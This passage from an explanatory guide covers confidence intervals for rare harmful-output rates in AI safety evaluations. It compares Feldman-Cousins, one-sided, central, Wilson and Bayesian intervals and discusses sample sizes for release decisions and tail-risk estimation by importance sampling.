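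The effect of the 0-only rule is indeed small. It lowers coverage by at most 1.2 percentage points at the 95% level, over a narrow range of true rates. In the simulated neutrino search, a method without switching had coverage between about 76% and 94%, because its cut-off came from a large-sample approximation that did not fit the problem. The Wald interval has 63% coverage at an expected count of 1, which is a much more urgent problem than switching for a team that still uses it.

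In *A Comparison of Limit Setting Methods for the On-Off Problem*, Rolke (2015) compared methods for estimating a signal when the background is uncertain, and found that all of them undercover at least slightly in some cases. He notes that people generally accept a small amount of undercoverage in practice, but holds that a researcher whose method gives either an upper limit or a two-sided interval must choose between them before seeing the data.

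The comparison with whole counts is less convincing. In a belt built to guarantee its confidence level, whole counts can only raise coverage above that level, whereas switching can lower it below. The 0-or-1 rule misses up to 7.35% of the time instead of 5%, which is almost 50% more errors. A team also can't easily remove an uncertain background or a grader's mistakes, but it can avoid switching without collecting more outputs.

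*Comments on the Unified approach to the construction of Classical confidence intervals* (Wittek, Bartko and colleagues, 2007) raises a different objection, arguing that the expectation of 90% coverage was never justified. An upper limit or a central interval has 90% coverage if the researcher would report that same type of interval for every possible result. A researcher may even publish both, each with its own coverage guarantee. A rule that picks one of them according to the result is a third procedure, and Neyman's construction does not imply that its coverage is also 90%.

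Wittek and colleagues see the problem as the mixed rule's coverage varying across ranges of the true value. If coverage were 85% everywhere, the researcher could report 85%. They propose that, for low results, the upper limit should equal the upper end of the central interval. Pairing a 90% central interval with a 95% upper limit achieves this.

Their first point is correct. A team that has committed to the 0-only rule could honestly label its intervals 93.8% confidence intervals instead of 95%.

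Their second point matters less for harmful outputs. Coverage varies with the true rate for every strict method for whole counts, as the table shows for the two methods that do not switch. Under the Particle Data Group's definition, this is acceptable as long as coverage never drops below the stated level, so a mixed rule needs a correct minimum but not constant coverage. The expectation that Wittek and colleagues reject obviously comes from the quoted confidence level. Feldman and Cousins describe researchers who take limits and intervals from standard 90% tables and quote 90% for both, so a reader has no reason to assume a lower figure.

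Biller and Oser argue that Bayesian intervals are unaffected by switching. A Bayesian interval expresses a degree of belief given the observed count, and that belief does not depend on what the team would have reported after a different count. This is true for a reader who accepts the prior, but the choice between one-sided and two-sided Bayesian intervals still affects how often the team's intervals miss the true rate.

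Cousins (2026), in *Examples of statistical practice in elementary particle physics*, strongly discourages saying that a team found no evidence for a signal and therefore calculated an upper limit. The equivalent for an AI safety team would be writing that it saw no harmful outputs and therefore calculated an upper limit. The limit may be valid, because the team may have planned to report an upper limit whatever the count. But the coverage depends on what the team would have reported after, say, three harmful outputs, and a reader who sees only the zero count cannot know that.

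### Switches hidden in software and recipes

A team can also switch without deciding to, if its software or written procedure treats a count of zero differently. Putting the whole 5% on one side for a clean run, while giving central intervals for all other counts, is the 0-only rule. It looks like a correction when the clean run is considered alone, because the interval for a clean run cannot lie above the true rate and the whole 5% can then go to the chance that it lies below.

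The StatPages calculator page gives a similar rationale and describes years of deliberation over whether the interval should become one-sided when the count is zero or when every trial is an event. With 1,000 trials, putting the full 5% error probability on one side at these extremes lowers the minimum coverage to 93.8%.

Other software keeps the central interval and only changes its label. For no events in 1,000 trials, the statistics package Stata (2008) gives an upper limit of 0.369% and labels it a one-sided 97.5% interval. The label is accurate because the limit is too low in at most 2.5% of evaluations. This limit is also the upper end of the central interval, so a team that uses this output when there are no events and the ordinary output otherwise is not switching methods.

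GraphPad's *the meaning of 95 confidence when the numerator is zero*, a help page from another maker of statistics software, also explains that a "95%" interval for a count of zero has 97.5% confidence. The page says the advantage of this approach is consistency with the intervals for other counts. It suggests that readers who do not care about that consistency request a 90% interval, whose upper end is a 95% upper limit when the count is zero. This works for a team that reports one-sided limits whatever the count. If a team does this only for runs with a count of zero and requests 95% intervals otherwise, its reports follow the 0-only rule and lose the consistency that keeps coverage at 95%.

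The rule of three can have the same effect, because it applies only to runs with no harmful outputs and a team needs another method for the rest. If that method is a Clopper-Pearson calculator on its standard two-sided setting, the team reports an upper limit when k = 0 and a two-sided interval when k ≥ 1. The team is then switching based on the result, even though each formula is correct and each result is labeled 95%. An evaluation guide recommends the same switch if it gives the rule of three for zero events and an exact two-sided interval for one or more.

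A team can detect this kind of switch by entering zero events and then one event into the procedure and checking the upper end each time. At the 95% level with 1,000 trials, a procedure that always gives one-sided limits has an upper end of about 0.30% for no events and 0.47% for one. A procedure that always gives central intervals has about 0.37% and 0.56%. Getting 0.30% for no events and 0.56% for one indicates the 0-only rule. To detect the 0-or-1 rule, the team also has to enter two events and check whether the upper end is 0.63%, as for a one-sided limit, or 0.72%, as for a central interval.

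The problem remains if a team uses a better two-sided interval but reports it only after some counts. Biller and Oser write that experiments at the Large Hadron Collider commonly use a separate method for upper limits to judge whether an observation is significant, and typically report a Feldman-Cousins interval if it is. They note that this violates the principle behind the Feldman-Cousins method, in which the construction itself determines whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided.

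## Computing a Feldman-Cousins interval

A Feldman-Cousins interval comes from Neyman's construction with a particular ordering rule. If the grader makes no mistakes, the interval includes zero only when the run has no harmful outputs.

### Ranking counts by likelihood ratio

For each assumed expected count μ, the team calculates a ratio for every possible count k:

R = P(k | μ) / P(k | best allowed μ)

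P(k | μ) is the probability of k events if the expected count is μ. The best allowed μ is the expected count that makes k events most probable, out of all the values that can exist. Without false alarms this is k itself, so the Poisson formula gives:

R = (μ/k)^k × e^(k − μ) for k ≥ 1, and R = e^(−μ) for k = 0

R is 1 if no other expected count explains the result better than μ, and it falls towards zero as μ explains the result less well. Statisticians call P(k | μ) a likelihood when they hold the count k fixed and vary μ, so R is a ratio of two likelihoods.

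For each value of μ, the team adds counts to the acceptance region in decreasing order of R until their total probability reaches the confidence level. The rest of Neyman's procedure stays the same, and the team reads the interval from the finished belt.

Ranking counts by the ratio can give a quite different order from ranking them by probability alone. At an expected count of 3.0, a clean run has a probability of 5.0% and eight events have a probability of 0.8%, so the most-probable-first rule adds zero long before eight. The probability of eight events is at most 14.0%, at an expected count of 8, so their ratio is 0.058. The probability of a clean run reaches 100% at an expected count of zero, so its ratio is 0.050. The ratio therefore ranks eight just ahead of zero.

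Feldman and Cousins at first believed this ordering was new. Cousins recalls in his lectures that they searched the statistics literature on intervals and found no precedent. Shortly before publication, Feldman realised they should also have looked under hypothesis tests. The standard textbook by Kendall and Stuart had long described the equivalent test, the likelihood-ratio test.

### The limit for zero events by hand

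The upper end of the interval for a clean run is the expected count at which zero drops out of the acceptance region. Zero stays in the region for any expected count below 3.00, because a clean run then has a probability above 5% and the other counts total less than 95%. The next table works through the region for an expected count of 3.0, with the counts ordered by their ratio.

| Count | Probability at 3.0 | Highest probability at any expected count | R | Running total |
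|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22.4% | 22.4% | 1.000 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 16.8% | 19.5% | 0.860 | 39.2% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 27.1% | 0.828 | 61.6% |
| 5 | 10.1% | 17.5% | 0.575 | 71.7% |
| 1 | 14.9% | 36.8% | 0.406 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 5.0% | 16.1% | 0.314 | 91.7% |
| 7 | 2.2% | 14.9% | 0.145 | 93.8% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 14.0% | 0.058 | 94.6% |
| 0 | 5.0% | 100% | 0.050 | 99.6% |

The counts from 1 to 8 have a total probability of 94.6%, just short of 95%. Zero is next in the ranking, so it enters the region, and an expected count of 3.0 remains compatible with a run that has no harmful outputs.

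At an expected count of 3.1 the order is the same, but the probability of a clean run has fallen to 4.5%. The probabilities of counts 1 to 8 now total 95.03%, so the region is complete without zero. Zero leaves the region at an expected count of 3.092, and the published limit is 3.09. A clean run of 1,000 trials therefore gives an interval from 0 to 0.309% for the rate of harmful outputs.

At the changeover, the counts outside the region have a total probability of 5%, the most allowed for misses, with 4.54% from a clean run and 0.46% from nine or more events. The limit therefore lies between the one-sided limit of 3.00, where a clean run has a probability of 5%, and the central limit of 3.69, where it has a probability of 2.5%.

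### Intervals for zero to five events

The next table compares Feldman and Cousins's published 95% intervals with the one-sided upper limit and the central interval. The rates are for 1,000 trials.

| Events | One-sided limit, expected count | Central, expected count | Feldman-Cousins, expected count | One-sided limit, rate | Central, rate | Feldman-Cousins, rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 to 3.69 | 0 to 3.09 | 0.300% | 0 to 0.369% | 0 to 0.309% |
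| 1 | 4.74 | 0.03 to 5.57 | 0.05 to 5.14 | 0.474% | 0.003% to 0.557% | 0.005% to 0.514% |
| 2 | 6.30 | 0.24 to 7.22 | 0.36 to 6.72 | 0.630% | 0.024% to 0.722% | 0.036% to 0.672% |
| 3 | 7.75 | 0.62 to 8.77 | 0.82 to 8.25 | 0.775% | 0.062% to 0.877% | 0.082% to 0.825% |
| 4 | 9.15 | 1.09 to 10.24 | 1.37 to 9.76 | 0.915% | 0.109% to 1.024% | 0.137% to 0.976% |
| 5 | 10.51 | 1.62 to 11.67 | 1.84 to 11.26 | 1.051% | 0.162% to 1.167% | 0.184% to 1.126% |

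For all six counts, the Feldman-Cousins interval lies within the central interval, and its upper end is higher than the one-sided limit.

A single confirmed event puts the lower end of the interval above zero. If the true rate were zero, no event could happen, so the acceptance region for an expected count of zero contains only the count zero. The same is true for very small expected counts μ, as long as the probability of seeing no events, e^(−μ), is at least 95%. That probability falls to 95% at μ = 0.051, so with 1,000 trials, one event rules out rates below about 1 in 19,500.

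The lower end for one event stays above zero at stricter confidence levels. At 99% it is 0.01, because the equation becomes e^(−μ) = 0.99. This assumes the event was real. If the grader sometimes raises false alarms, the belt must allow for them, and the lower end can fall to zero.

For one to four events, the lower end is the expected count at which the probability of seeing at least that many events reaches 5%, instead of the central interval's 2.5%. For five events, that rule would give 1.97, but the published value is 1.84 because the ranking changes at a lower expected count. A count of k outranks zero when the expected count exceeds k/e, which is 1.84 for five events. Above that value, five enters the region before zero, and the region doesn't reach 95% until zero is added, so it includes both. This switch doesn't depend on the confidence level, which is why the lower end for five events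 is also 1.84 in the 90% table.

### The binomial version

A team can replace the Poisson formula with the binomial one and apply the same rule directly to the rate p. The best allowed rate for k events is then the observed share, k/N. Cousins and colleagues describe this as inverting the likelihood-ratio test, because the interval consists of the rates that the test does not reject.

```
input: N trials, k_observed events, level (such as 0.95)

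accepted = empty list
for each p on a fine grid from 0 to 1:
    for k = 0 to N:
        prob[k] = binomial probability of k events at rate p
        best[k] = binomial probability of k events at rate k/N
        R[k]    = prob[k] / best[k]

    region = empty set
    total  = 0
    for each k in order of decreasing R[k]:
        add k to region
        total = total + prob[k]
        if total >= level: stop adding counts

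    if k_observed is in region: add p to accepted

report the smallest and largest p in accepted
```

For k = 0 and k = N, the best probability is 1. Feldman and Cousins used steps of 0.005 in the expected count, which was enough for limits accurate to 0.01. With 1,000 trials, each step is 0.0005 percentage points in the rate.

With no events in 1,000 trials, the binomial version gives an upper end of 0.308%, while dividing 3.09 by 1,000 gives 0.309%. The difference matters more in a small evaluation. With no events in 20 trials, the binomial upper end is 14.3%, while dividing 3.09 by 20 gives 15.5%. For the same 20 trials, the one-sided binomial limit is 13.9%, and the Clopper-Pearson interval ends at 16.8%.

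### Why coverage holds without a switching decision

Neyman's proof applies to this belt unchanged, because the team fixes every acceptance region before it sees the data. The belt already determines whether an interval starts at zero, so the team makes no later choice that could change a region.

The next table compares the belt with the 0-only rule near the expected counts at which that rule fails. The row for 3.0 is again just above 2.996.

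| True expected count | Counts whose interval contains it, 0-only rule | Coverage | Counts whose interval contains it, Feldman-Cousins | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 | 0 to 7 | 99.0% | 0 to 7 | 99.0% |
| 3.0 | 1 to 7 | **93.8%** | 0 to 8 | 99.6% |
| 3.25 | 1 to 7 | **94.3%** | 1 to 8 | 95.5% |
| 3.5 | 1 to 8 | 96.0% | 1 to 8 | 96.0% |
| 5.25 | 1 to 10 | 97.6% | 2 to 11 | 95.9% |

When the expected count is 3.25, both methods produce intervals that exclude it if the run has no harmful outputs. The team adds counts to the Feldman-Cousins belt until their total probability reaches 95%, so the belt includes a count of eight to make up for leaving out zero.

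The same correction works for Physicist X's continuous measurement. At a true value of 2.0, the likelihood-ratio belt accepts results from 0.36 to 3.64, which raises coverage from 85% to exactly 90%. However, the upper limits near zero become looser. After a measurement of exactly zero, the 90% interval ends at 1.64, which is also the ordinary 95% upper limit, instead of 1.28. Feldman and Cousins describe this loosening as necessary to repair the coverage.

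For a clean evaluation, the upper end rises much less, by 3% at the 95% level (from 3.00 to 3.09) and by 6% at the 90% level (from 2.30 to 2.44). Because counts are whole numbers, the region can exclude a very unlikely group of high counts and leave most of the error allowance for excluding a count of zero.

Wittek and colleagues correctly object that the automatic change from an upper limit to a two-sided interval is not unique to the likelihood ratio. A central interval also starts at zero after a run with no events and above zero after one event. A team that always uses the same confidence belt, central or otherwise, avoids the switching problem. The ordering rule affects how long the intervals are and how the errors divide between the two sides.

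### Replacing 3.09 with the rule of three

Teams know the rule of three better than the Feldman-Cousins upper limit of 3.09 for zero events, so a team might report 3.00 after a run with no events and use the Feldman-Cousins belt for all other runs. This changes the interval only when the count is zero, so coverage changes only when the true expected count is between 3.00 and 3.09.

Just above 3.00, the team's interval contains the true value only if the count is between 1 and 8. The sum is:

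- probability of no events: 5.00%
- probability of nine or more events: 0.38%
- coverage: 100% − 5.00% − 0.38% = 94.6%

If the team repeated the evaluation 10,000 times at this true rate, about 538 intervals would miss it, compared with the 500 allowed at a 95% level. Coverage then rises steadily with the expected count and returns to 95% at 3.09. In an evaluation with 1,000 trials, coverage is below 95% for true rates from 0.300% to 0.309%.

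The corresponding mistake at the 90% level is to replace 2.44 with 2.30. Coverage then falls to 89.1% for true means just above 2.30 and recovers by 2.44. The 0-only rule lowers coverage further at both levels because its acceptance regions leave out one more high count.

This error is small and easy to avoid. A team that wants a simple number for a clean run can round up and report 3.1/N, which slightly lengthens the interval. Lengthening an interval never reduces coverage, so replacing 3.09 with the central value of 3.69 would also be safe. Shortening an interval can reduce coverage, and the team would have to recalculate the coverage of the whole belt to find out by how much.

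### Gaps in the accepted rates

Likelihood-ratio ordering, like the most-probable-first rule, can leave a gap in the set of accepted rates. Feldman and Cousins call this a mild pathology and say it happens because counts are whole numbers.

At a 94% confidence level, a result of eight events is compatible with expected counts of 3.0 and 4.0 but not with 3.4. At 3.0, the counts from 1 to 7 have a total probability of 93.8%, so the acceptance region needs one more count, and eight is added. At 3.4, the same seven counts total 94.4%, so the region is complete without eight. At 4.0, their total is down to 93.1%, and eight is added again. With 1,000 trials, the accepted rates would include 0.30% and 0.40% but not 0.34%.

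It would be odd to report that 0.34% is ruled out when rates on both sides are not. Feldman and Cousins fill such gaps, and the pseudocode does the same by reporting only the smallest and largest accepted rates. They found that this adds little overcoverage compared with what already results from counts being whole numbers. At the 95% level with no false alarms, the accepted values for zero to five events have no gaps.

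### Computing cost and a tempting shortcut

The one-sided and central limits each come from a single equation, but the Feldman-Cousins interval requires a whole belt because the two ends of each region depend on each other. For an evaluation with one unknown rate, a grid of 10,000 rates and 100 possible counts requires about a million ratios, which an ordinary computer can calculate in seconds. A team can also use the published tables.

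The cost grows quickly in problems with more unknowns. Karbach (2011), in *Feldman-Cousins Confidence Levels*, sets out the general recipe, which replaces exact sums with simulated datasets:

1. Assume one set of true values and simulate many results from it.
2. Calculate −2 ln R for each simulated result. This is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse.
3. Find the cut-off below which the required share of simulated results falls, such as 95%.
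4. Accept every possible result whose value lies below the cut-off, and repeat the process for the next set of true values.

Karbach notes that such calculations often need thousands of simulated datasets. If the model has unknown quantities besides the one of interest, the computer must also refit them for every dataset.

Researchers can avoid the simulations by using a fixed cut-off from large-sample theory, which is 3.84 for one unknown parameter at the 95% level. The cut-off works when there is plenty of data and the true value is far from any boundary. Karbach warns that correct coverage is not guaranteed near a boundary, and a very low rate of harmful output is close to the boundary at zero.

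The shortcut fails badly when there are no events. In that case −2 ln R is 2μ, so the cut-off of 3.84 gives an upper end of 1.92 instead of 3.09. With 1,000 trials, the team would report a rate of at most 0.19%. If the true rate is just above that, 14.7% of evaluations have no events, and their intervals fall below the true rate. Another 1.4% have six or more events, and their intervals lie above it, so coverage is about 84%. Cousins and colleagues cite a review of thirteen binomial methods by Stein Emil Vollset, who also found likelihood-ratio intervals too narrow when none or all of the trials are events.

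In the neutrino search that Feldman and Cousins simulated, the large-sample cut-off for two unknowns at the 90% level was 4.61, but the correct cut-off ranged from about 2.4 to 6.6 depending on the true values. Software output labeled as a likelihood-ratio interval may still be based on the fixed cut-off, so a team should check that its software calculates a separate acceptance region for each rate.

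### How strongly a result counts against one rate

The ranking also shows how strongly a result counts against a particular threshold that a team cares about, such as a rate of 0.5%. With 1,000 trials, that rate gives an expected count of 5. The counts from 1 to 13 then all rank ahead of zero, and their total probability is 99.26%. After a run with no harmful outputs, 0.5% therefore lies outside the interval at any confidence level up to 99.26% and inside it at any higher level.

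Cousins calls this borderline level the "p-CL". It equals one minus the p-value, where the p-value is the smallest error rate at which the corresponding test would reject the threshold. The CDF collaboration at Fermilab used the Feldman-Cousins ordering in an early measurement of a quantity related to the difference between matter and antimatter, and reported a borderline level of 93% for the value zero.

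The number describes one result, and the team could not have known it in advance, so finding 99.26% does not mean that the method has 99.26% coverage. If the team also reports an interval, it has to use the confidence level it chose before the run.

### Why the upper end is not an ordinary upper limit

When a run produces no harmful outputs, the interval is 0 to 0.309%. Feldman and Cousins call this an upper limit, but the 95% confidence level applies to the interval as a whole, over all possible counts. Wittek and colleagues warn that readers can easily mistake the upper end for a standard one-sided limit.

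Wittek and colleagues calculated how often the upper end of a nominal 90% interval lies above the true value when the expected background is three events. They used a smoothed version of the Poisson distribution to remove the effect of counts being whole numbers. The share varied from 94.4% to 100%, depending on the true value, so the upper end was more conservative than a 90% limit but had no single confidence level. They suggest calling it the upper edge of the confidence interval, even when the lower edge is at zero.

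The 95% belt without background behaves similarly. If the true expected count is below 3.09, the upper end is never too low. Just above 3.09, it is too low when an evaluation finds no events, which happens 4.5% of the time, so its one-sided coverage is 95.5%. Just above 5.14, it is too low after either zero events or one, and the coverage is 96.4%.

The value 0.309% is therefore a conservative 95% upper limit, but it should not be read as a 97.5% limit. The upper end of a 95% central interval can be read that way, whereas the Feldman-Cousins interval divides its 5% unevenly, and the division changes with the true rate.

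A team that needs both a one-sided upper limit and a Feldman-Cousins interval can publish both. Cousins notes that the upper end of the Feldman-Cousins interval can appear alongside the traditional upper limit. If 1,000 trials produce no harmful outputs, the report would give a 95% one-sided limit of 0.300% and a 95% Feldman-Cousins interval from 0 to 0.309%. Each keeps its own coverage guarantee, provided the team labels them separately and would have published both whatever the count.

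## Choosing a reporting rule and a sample size before the run

Before the first trial, a team has to decide how it will report every possible count and how many trials it will run. The two decisions are linked, because the upper end of the interval after a run with no harmful outputs depends on the reporting rule. The table compares four rules at the 95% level, all with at least 95% coverage at every true rate.

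| Rule | Upper end after no events | Guarantee | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided upper limit for every count | 3.00/N | Too low in at most 5% of evaluations | Is the rate below a set maximum? |
| Feldman-Cousins interval for every count | 3.09/N | Misses in at most 5%, divided unevenly between the two sides | Which rates fit this count? |
| Central interval for every count | 3.69/N | Misses in at most 2.5% on each side | Which rates fit, if readers will also use each end alone? |
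| 97.5% one-sided limit after no events, 95% central interval otherwise | 3.69/N | Same as the central interval | The same, for readers who expect a limit after a clean run |

### Matched limits

The last rule follows the proposal by Wittek and colleagues to set the upper limit equal to the upper end of the central interval. At the 95% level, this means using a 97.5% one-sided limit, which is 3.69 expected events after a run with no harmful outputs.

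With 1,000 trials, the team would report "at most 0.37%, at 97.5% confidence" after no events and "0.003% to 0.56%, at 95% confidence" after one. Both ranges come from the central belt, and only the label on the first is new, so the coverage stays the same.

The 97.5% upper limit also equals the upper end of the 95% central interval at higher counts. After one event, both are 5.57 expected events, and reporting the limit instead of the interval only extends the range down to zero. A team could therefore choose between the two after seeing the count and still have at least 95% coverage. But after a run with no events, the 97.5% limit is looser than the 95% limit, and the team needs 23% more trials to bring it down to the same rate. Readers may also wonder why the confidence level changes from one report to the next. Feldman-Cousins intervals have no matching limit, because the one-sided coverage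 of their upper end varies with the true rate.

### Release decisions, estimates and comparisons

Suppose a developer will release a model only if its rate of harmful output is below 0.1%. The developer wants to avoid releasing a model whose true rate is 0.1% or higher. If it always calculates the 95% upper limit and approves the model when that limit is below 0.1%, it makes this mistake in at most 5% of evaluations. A two-sided rule uses part of the 5% allowance to provide a lower limit, which would not change any of these decisions.

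The reporting rule can determine whether a model passes. With one event in 5,000 trials, the one-sided upper limit is 0.095%, while the Feldman-Cousins interval ends at 0.103% and the central interval at 0.111%. The model passes only under the one-sided rule, so a team that chose its rule after seeing the count could choose the result.

A team that wants to estimate the rate of harmful outputs needs a lower limit as well as an upper limit. After 30 events in 1,000 trials, the one-sided result is "at most about 4%", a range that still starts at zero even though the model clearly produces harmful outputs.

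Comparing two models also requires a two-sided interval, which the team should calculate for the ratio of their rates. Suppose an old model produces eight events in 1,000 trials and a new one produces one. The central intervals are 0.35% to 1.58% for the old model and 0.003% to 0.56% for the new one. They overlap, which might suggest that the models could have the same rate.

Cousins and colleagues describe a more direct method, dating from 1940, that starts from the total number of events, here nine. If the models had equal rates, each event would be equally likely to come from either, so the new model's count would follow a binomial distribution with nine trials and a probability of one half. The new model produced one of the nine events, and the Clopper-Pearson interval for its share is 0.3% to 48.2%, which excludes one half. Converted into a ratio, this puts the new model's rate between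 0.3% and 93% of the old model's.

The same calculation shows how much data is needed to compare two models. If the new model has no events, the old one must have at least six in the same number of trials before the 95% interval excludes equal rates. At an old rate of 0.1%, a run of 3,000 trials produces three events on average. With 10,000 trials per model, the old model has a 93% chance of producing at least six.

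### Rules that give up strict coverage

Three other intervals are popular because their average coverage is closer to 95%, although their coverage falls below 95% for some true rates.

- The Wilson interval contains every rate p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of p. Unlike the Wald interval, it calculates the standard error from p itself. Its ends are [k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k(N − k)/N + 0.96)] / (N + 3.84).
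- The mid-P interval uses the Clopper-Pearson equations but includes only half the probability of the observed count. For a clean run the equation becomes ½ × e^(−U) = 0.025, so the two-sided interval ends at 3.00, the same value as the rule of three.
- The Jeffreys interval is the middle 95% of a Bayesian distribution that starts from a particular prior, Beta(½, ½). After a clean run, the usual version starts at zero.

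The next table compares them with two strict intervals, using the Poisson approximation. The last column gives a true expected count at which coverage is low.

| Interval | No events | One event | Coverage at a weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 0 to 3.84 | 0.18 to 5.66 | 83.8%, just below 0.18 |
| Mid-P | 0 to 3.00 | 0.05 to 4.93 | 91.7%, just above 3.00 |
| Jeffreys | 0 to 2.51 | 0.11 to 4.67 | 89.8%, just below 0.11 |
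| Feldman-Cousins | 0 to 3.09 | 0.05 to 5.14 | never below 95% |
| Central | 0 to 3.69 | 0.03 to 5.57 | never below 95% |

Wilson's weak point comes from its lower limit, which is an expected count of 0.1765 after a single event. If the true expected count is slightly smaller, the interval misses it in every run with at least one event, which is 16.2% of runs. With 1,000 trials, that expected count corresponds to a harmful-output rate of about 1 in 5,700, well within the range that matters.

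Brown and colleagues accept such dips in coverage in return for shorter intervals, but offer corrections for the worst ones near zero. For Wilson, they reduce the lower limits after one, two and three events to 0.051, 0.355 and 0.818, which are also the Feldman-Cousins lower limits. For Jeffreys, they raise the upper limit after no events to the Clopper-Pearson value and set the lower limit after one event to zero. Some of the corrected intervals' most important values for rare events therefore come from strict methods.

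The journal printed several replies with their paper. George Casella objected to teaching students a method whose real coverage can fall short of the advertised level, writing that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" He argued that a computer can easily find short intervals with guaranteed coverage. Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta compared the choice to hiring a fortune teller, where one who is right more often than promised is preferable to one who is right less often. They also found that with 25 trials, the strict interval from the likelihood-ratio test, which is the Feldman-Cousins interval, was shorter on average than Wilson's for true rates below 10%.

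The advantage persists in large samples with few events. The Feldman-Cousins interval is shorter than the Wilson interval for every count from zero to five, so a team that gives up the coverage guarantee by using Wilson doesn't get a shorter interval. For samples above 40, Brown and colleagues favour the Agresti-Coull interval for its simplicity. After a clean run, its upper limit is 4.64/N, well above the Clopper-Pearson bound that they consider wasteful. The Jeffreys interval is shorter, with an upper limit of 2.51/N, but it misses the true value 9.6% of the time when the true expected count is just above 2.51.

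Cousins and colleagues consider the Wilson interval useful for quick estimates but recommend strict methods for published confidence intervals. They make an exception for mid-P where a second source of randomness smooths out the saw-tooth in coverage. This happens in comparisons of two rates, because the total number of events varies between repetitions. A single evaluation with a fixed number of trials has no such smoothing, so a release decision should rest on a strict rule.

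### The Bayesian option

A Bayesian analysis combines the prior with the observed count to give a posterior distribution, which describes what to believe after the run. For independent trials, a beta prior, Beta(a, b), is convenient because the posterior is also a beta distribution. After k events in N trials, it is Beta(a + k, b + N − k).

In *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025) apply this formula to each prompt in a benchmark. To compare the answers of two models, they use Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates as equally likely. For refusals of harmful requests, they use Beta(½, ½) because they expect a model to refuse a given prompt either almost always or almost never.

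The choice between an upper limit and a two-sided interval does not affect the posterior. In *Another Look at Confidence Intervals*, Biller and Oser describe upper bounds, central intervals and the interval of highest probability density as different portions of the same posterior. After 1,000 trials with no harmful outputs, the uniform prior gives a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.299% and a 95% probability that it is between 0.003% and 0.368%. Both statements are true, and a team can choose either one after seeing the count.

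These probabilities depend on the prior, most strongly when there are no events. With the uniform prior, the upper bound solves (1 − p)^(N+1) = 0.05, which is the rule of three with one extra trial. The Jeffreys prior has no equally simple equation, but its bound is close to 1.92/N for large N. The table compares the bounds for 1,000 trials with no events.

| | Uniform prior, Beta(1, 1) | Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½) |
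|---|---|---|
| Probability of a rate below 0.1%, before the run | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| Probability of a rate below 0.1%, after the run | 63% | 84% |
| 95% upper bound after the run | 0.299% | 0.192% |

Statisticians often describe both priors as uninformative, yet the second gives an upper bound 36% lower from the same data. Before the run, it assigns twenty times as much probability to rates below 0.1%, and a run with no events contains too little information to remove the difference. After five events, the upper bounds are about 1.05% and 0.98%, only 6% apart.

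Small samples make the problem worse. If a model gives ten harmless outputs to one prompt, the probability that its harmful rate on that prompt is below 5% is 43% with the uniform prior and 69% with the Jeffreys prior.

A posterior probability also doesn't guarantee coverage. With the uniform prior, the upper bounds for the expected count equal the one-sided limits of 3.00, 4.74 and 6.30, so they have 95% coverage. But the same prior's central interval after one event starts at 0.24, and if the true expected count is just below that, the central interval misses it in 21% of evaluations. A team that always reported the 95% upper bound from the Jeffreys prior would be wrong in 14.7% of evaluations if the true rate were just above 0.192%.

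The Bayesian approach suits a decision-maker who has prior information, such as results from an earlier version of the model, and can defend it to the people affected by the decision. The team should fix the prior before the run and report the result under at least one alternative prior. Choosing the prior after seeing the count would affect a clean result more than switching between interval types would.

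### How many trials to run

For a target rate of 0.1%, the smallest useful run is just large enough that zero events give an interval with an upper end of 0.1% or less. Its size is the numerator in the first table divided by 0.001. The next table rounds this size up to the nearest hundred and gives the chance of zero events, (1 − p)^N, at three values of the true rate p.

| Rule | Trials needed | Chance if the true rate is 0.1% | If it is 0.03% | If it is 0.01% |
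|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided upper limit | 3,000 | 5.0% | 41% | 74% |
| Feldman-Cousins | 3,100 | 4.5% | 39% | 73% |
| Central, or matched limits | 3,700 | 2.5% | 33% | 69% |

The first column of chances is the risk of approving a model that is exactly at the target. The other two show how often a safer model would pass. A model with a true rate of 0.03%, less than a third of the target, fails a 3,000-trial test 59% of the time, because a single harmful output pushes the limit above 0.1%. A model with a true rate of 0.01% still fails about a quarter of the time.

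A larger run can pass even if some events occur. Under the one-sided rule, the upper limit after two events is 6.30/N, so two events in 6,300 trials still give a limit below 0.1%. The next table shows how the chance of passing grows with run size.

| Trials | Most events that still pass | Chance of passing at 0.1% | At 0.03% | At 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0 | 5% | 41% | 74% |
| 4,750 | 1 | 5% | 58% | 92% |
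| 6,300 | 2 | 5% | 71% | 97% |
| 7,760 | 3 | 5% | 79% | 99% |
| 10,520 | 5 | 5% | 90% | 99.9% |

The chance of wrongly approving a model whose rate is at the target stays at 5%, so extra trials only reduce the chance of rejecting a safe model. The number to run depends on how safe the team thinks the model is. If the team expects a rate near 0.01%, 4,750 trials are probably enough. If it expects 0.03%, it needs more than twice as many to give the model a 90% chance of passing.

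The team has to fix the number of trials in advance. If it plans 3,000, sees one event and then extends the run to 4,750, a model whose true rate equals the target gets a second chance to pass, and its probability of passing rises above 5%.

### When the target is too low to count

The required number of trials is inversely proportional to the target rate. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials with no events, and generating and grading that many outputs costs money. Several recent methods instead estimate the probability of outputs that ordinary sampling would rarely produce.

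Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that produces harmful outputs much more often. They sample outputs from this version and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples.

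Suppose 200 of 500 outputs from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 4,000 times less likely to produce each one. Together they count as 200/4,000 = 0.05 of an event, so the estimated rate is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues estimated probabilities of about this size from 500 samples. Across their tests, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer outputs.

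The main assumption is that the unsafe version can produce every harmful output that the original can. In practice, it must also produce the important ones often enough to appear in the sample. The method requires access to the model's weights and a judge that recognises harmful outputs reliably. The method also estimates the probability for only one prompt at a time, and that probability can depend heavily on wording. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million, but one paraphrase raised it to 19%. Estimating the rate for a whole pool of prompts therefore still requires a good sample of them.

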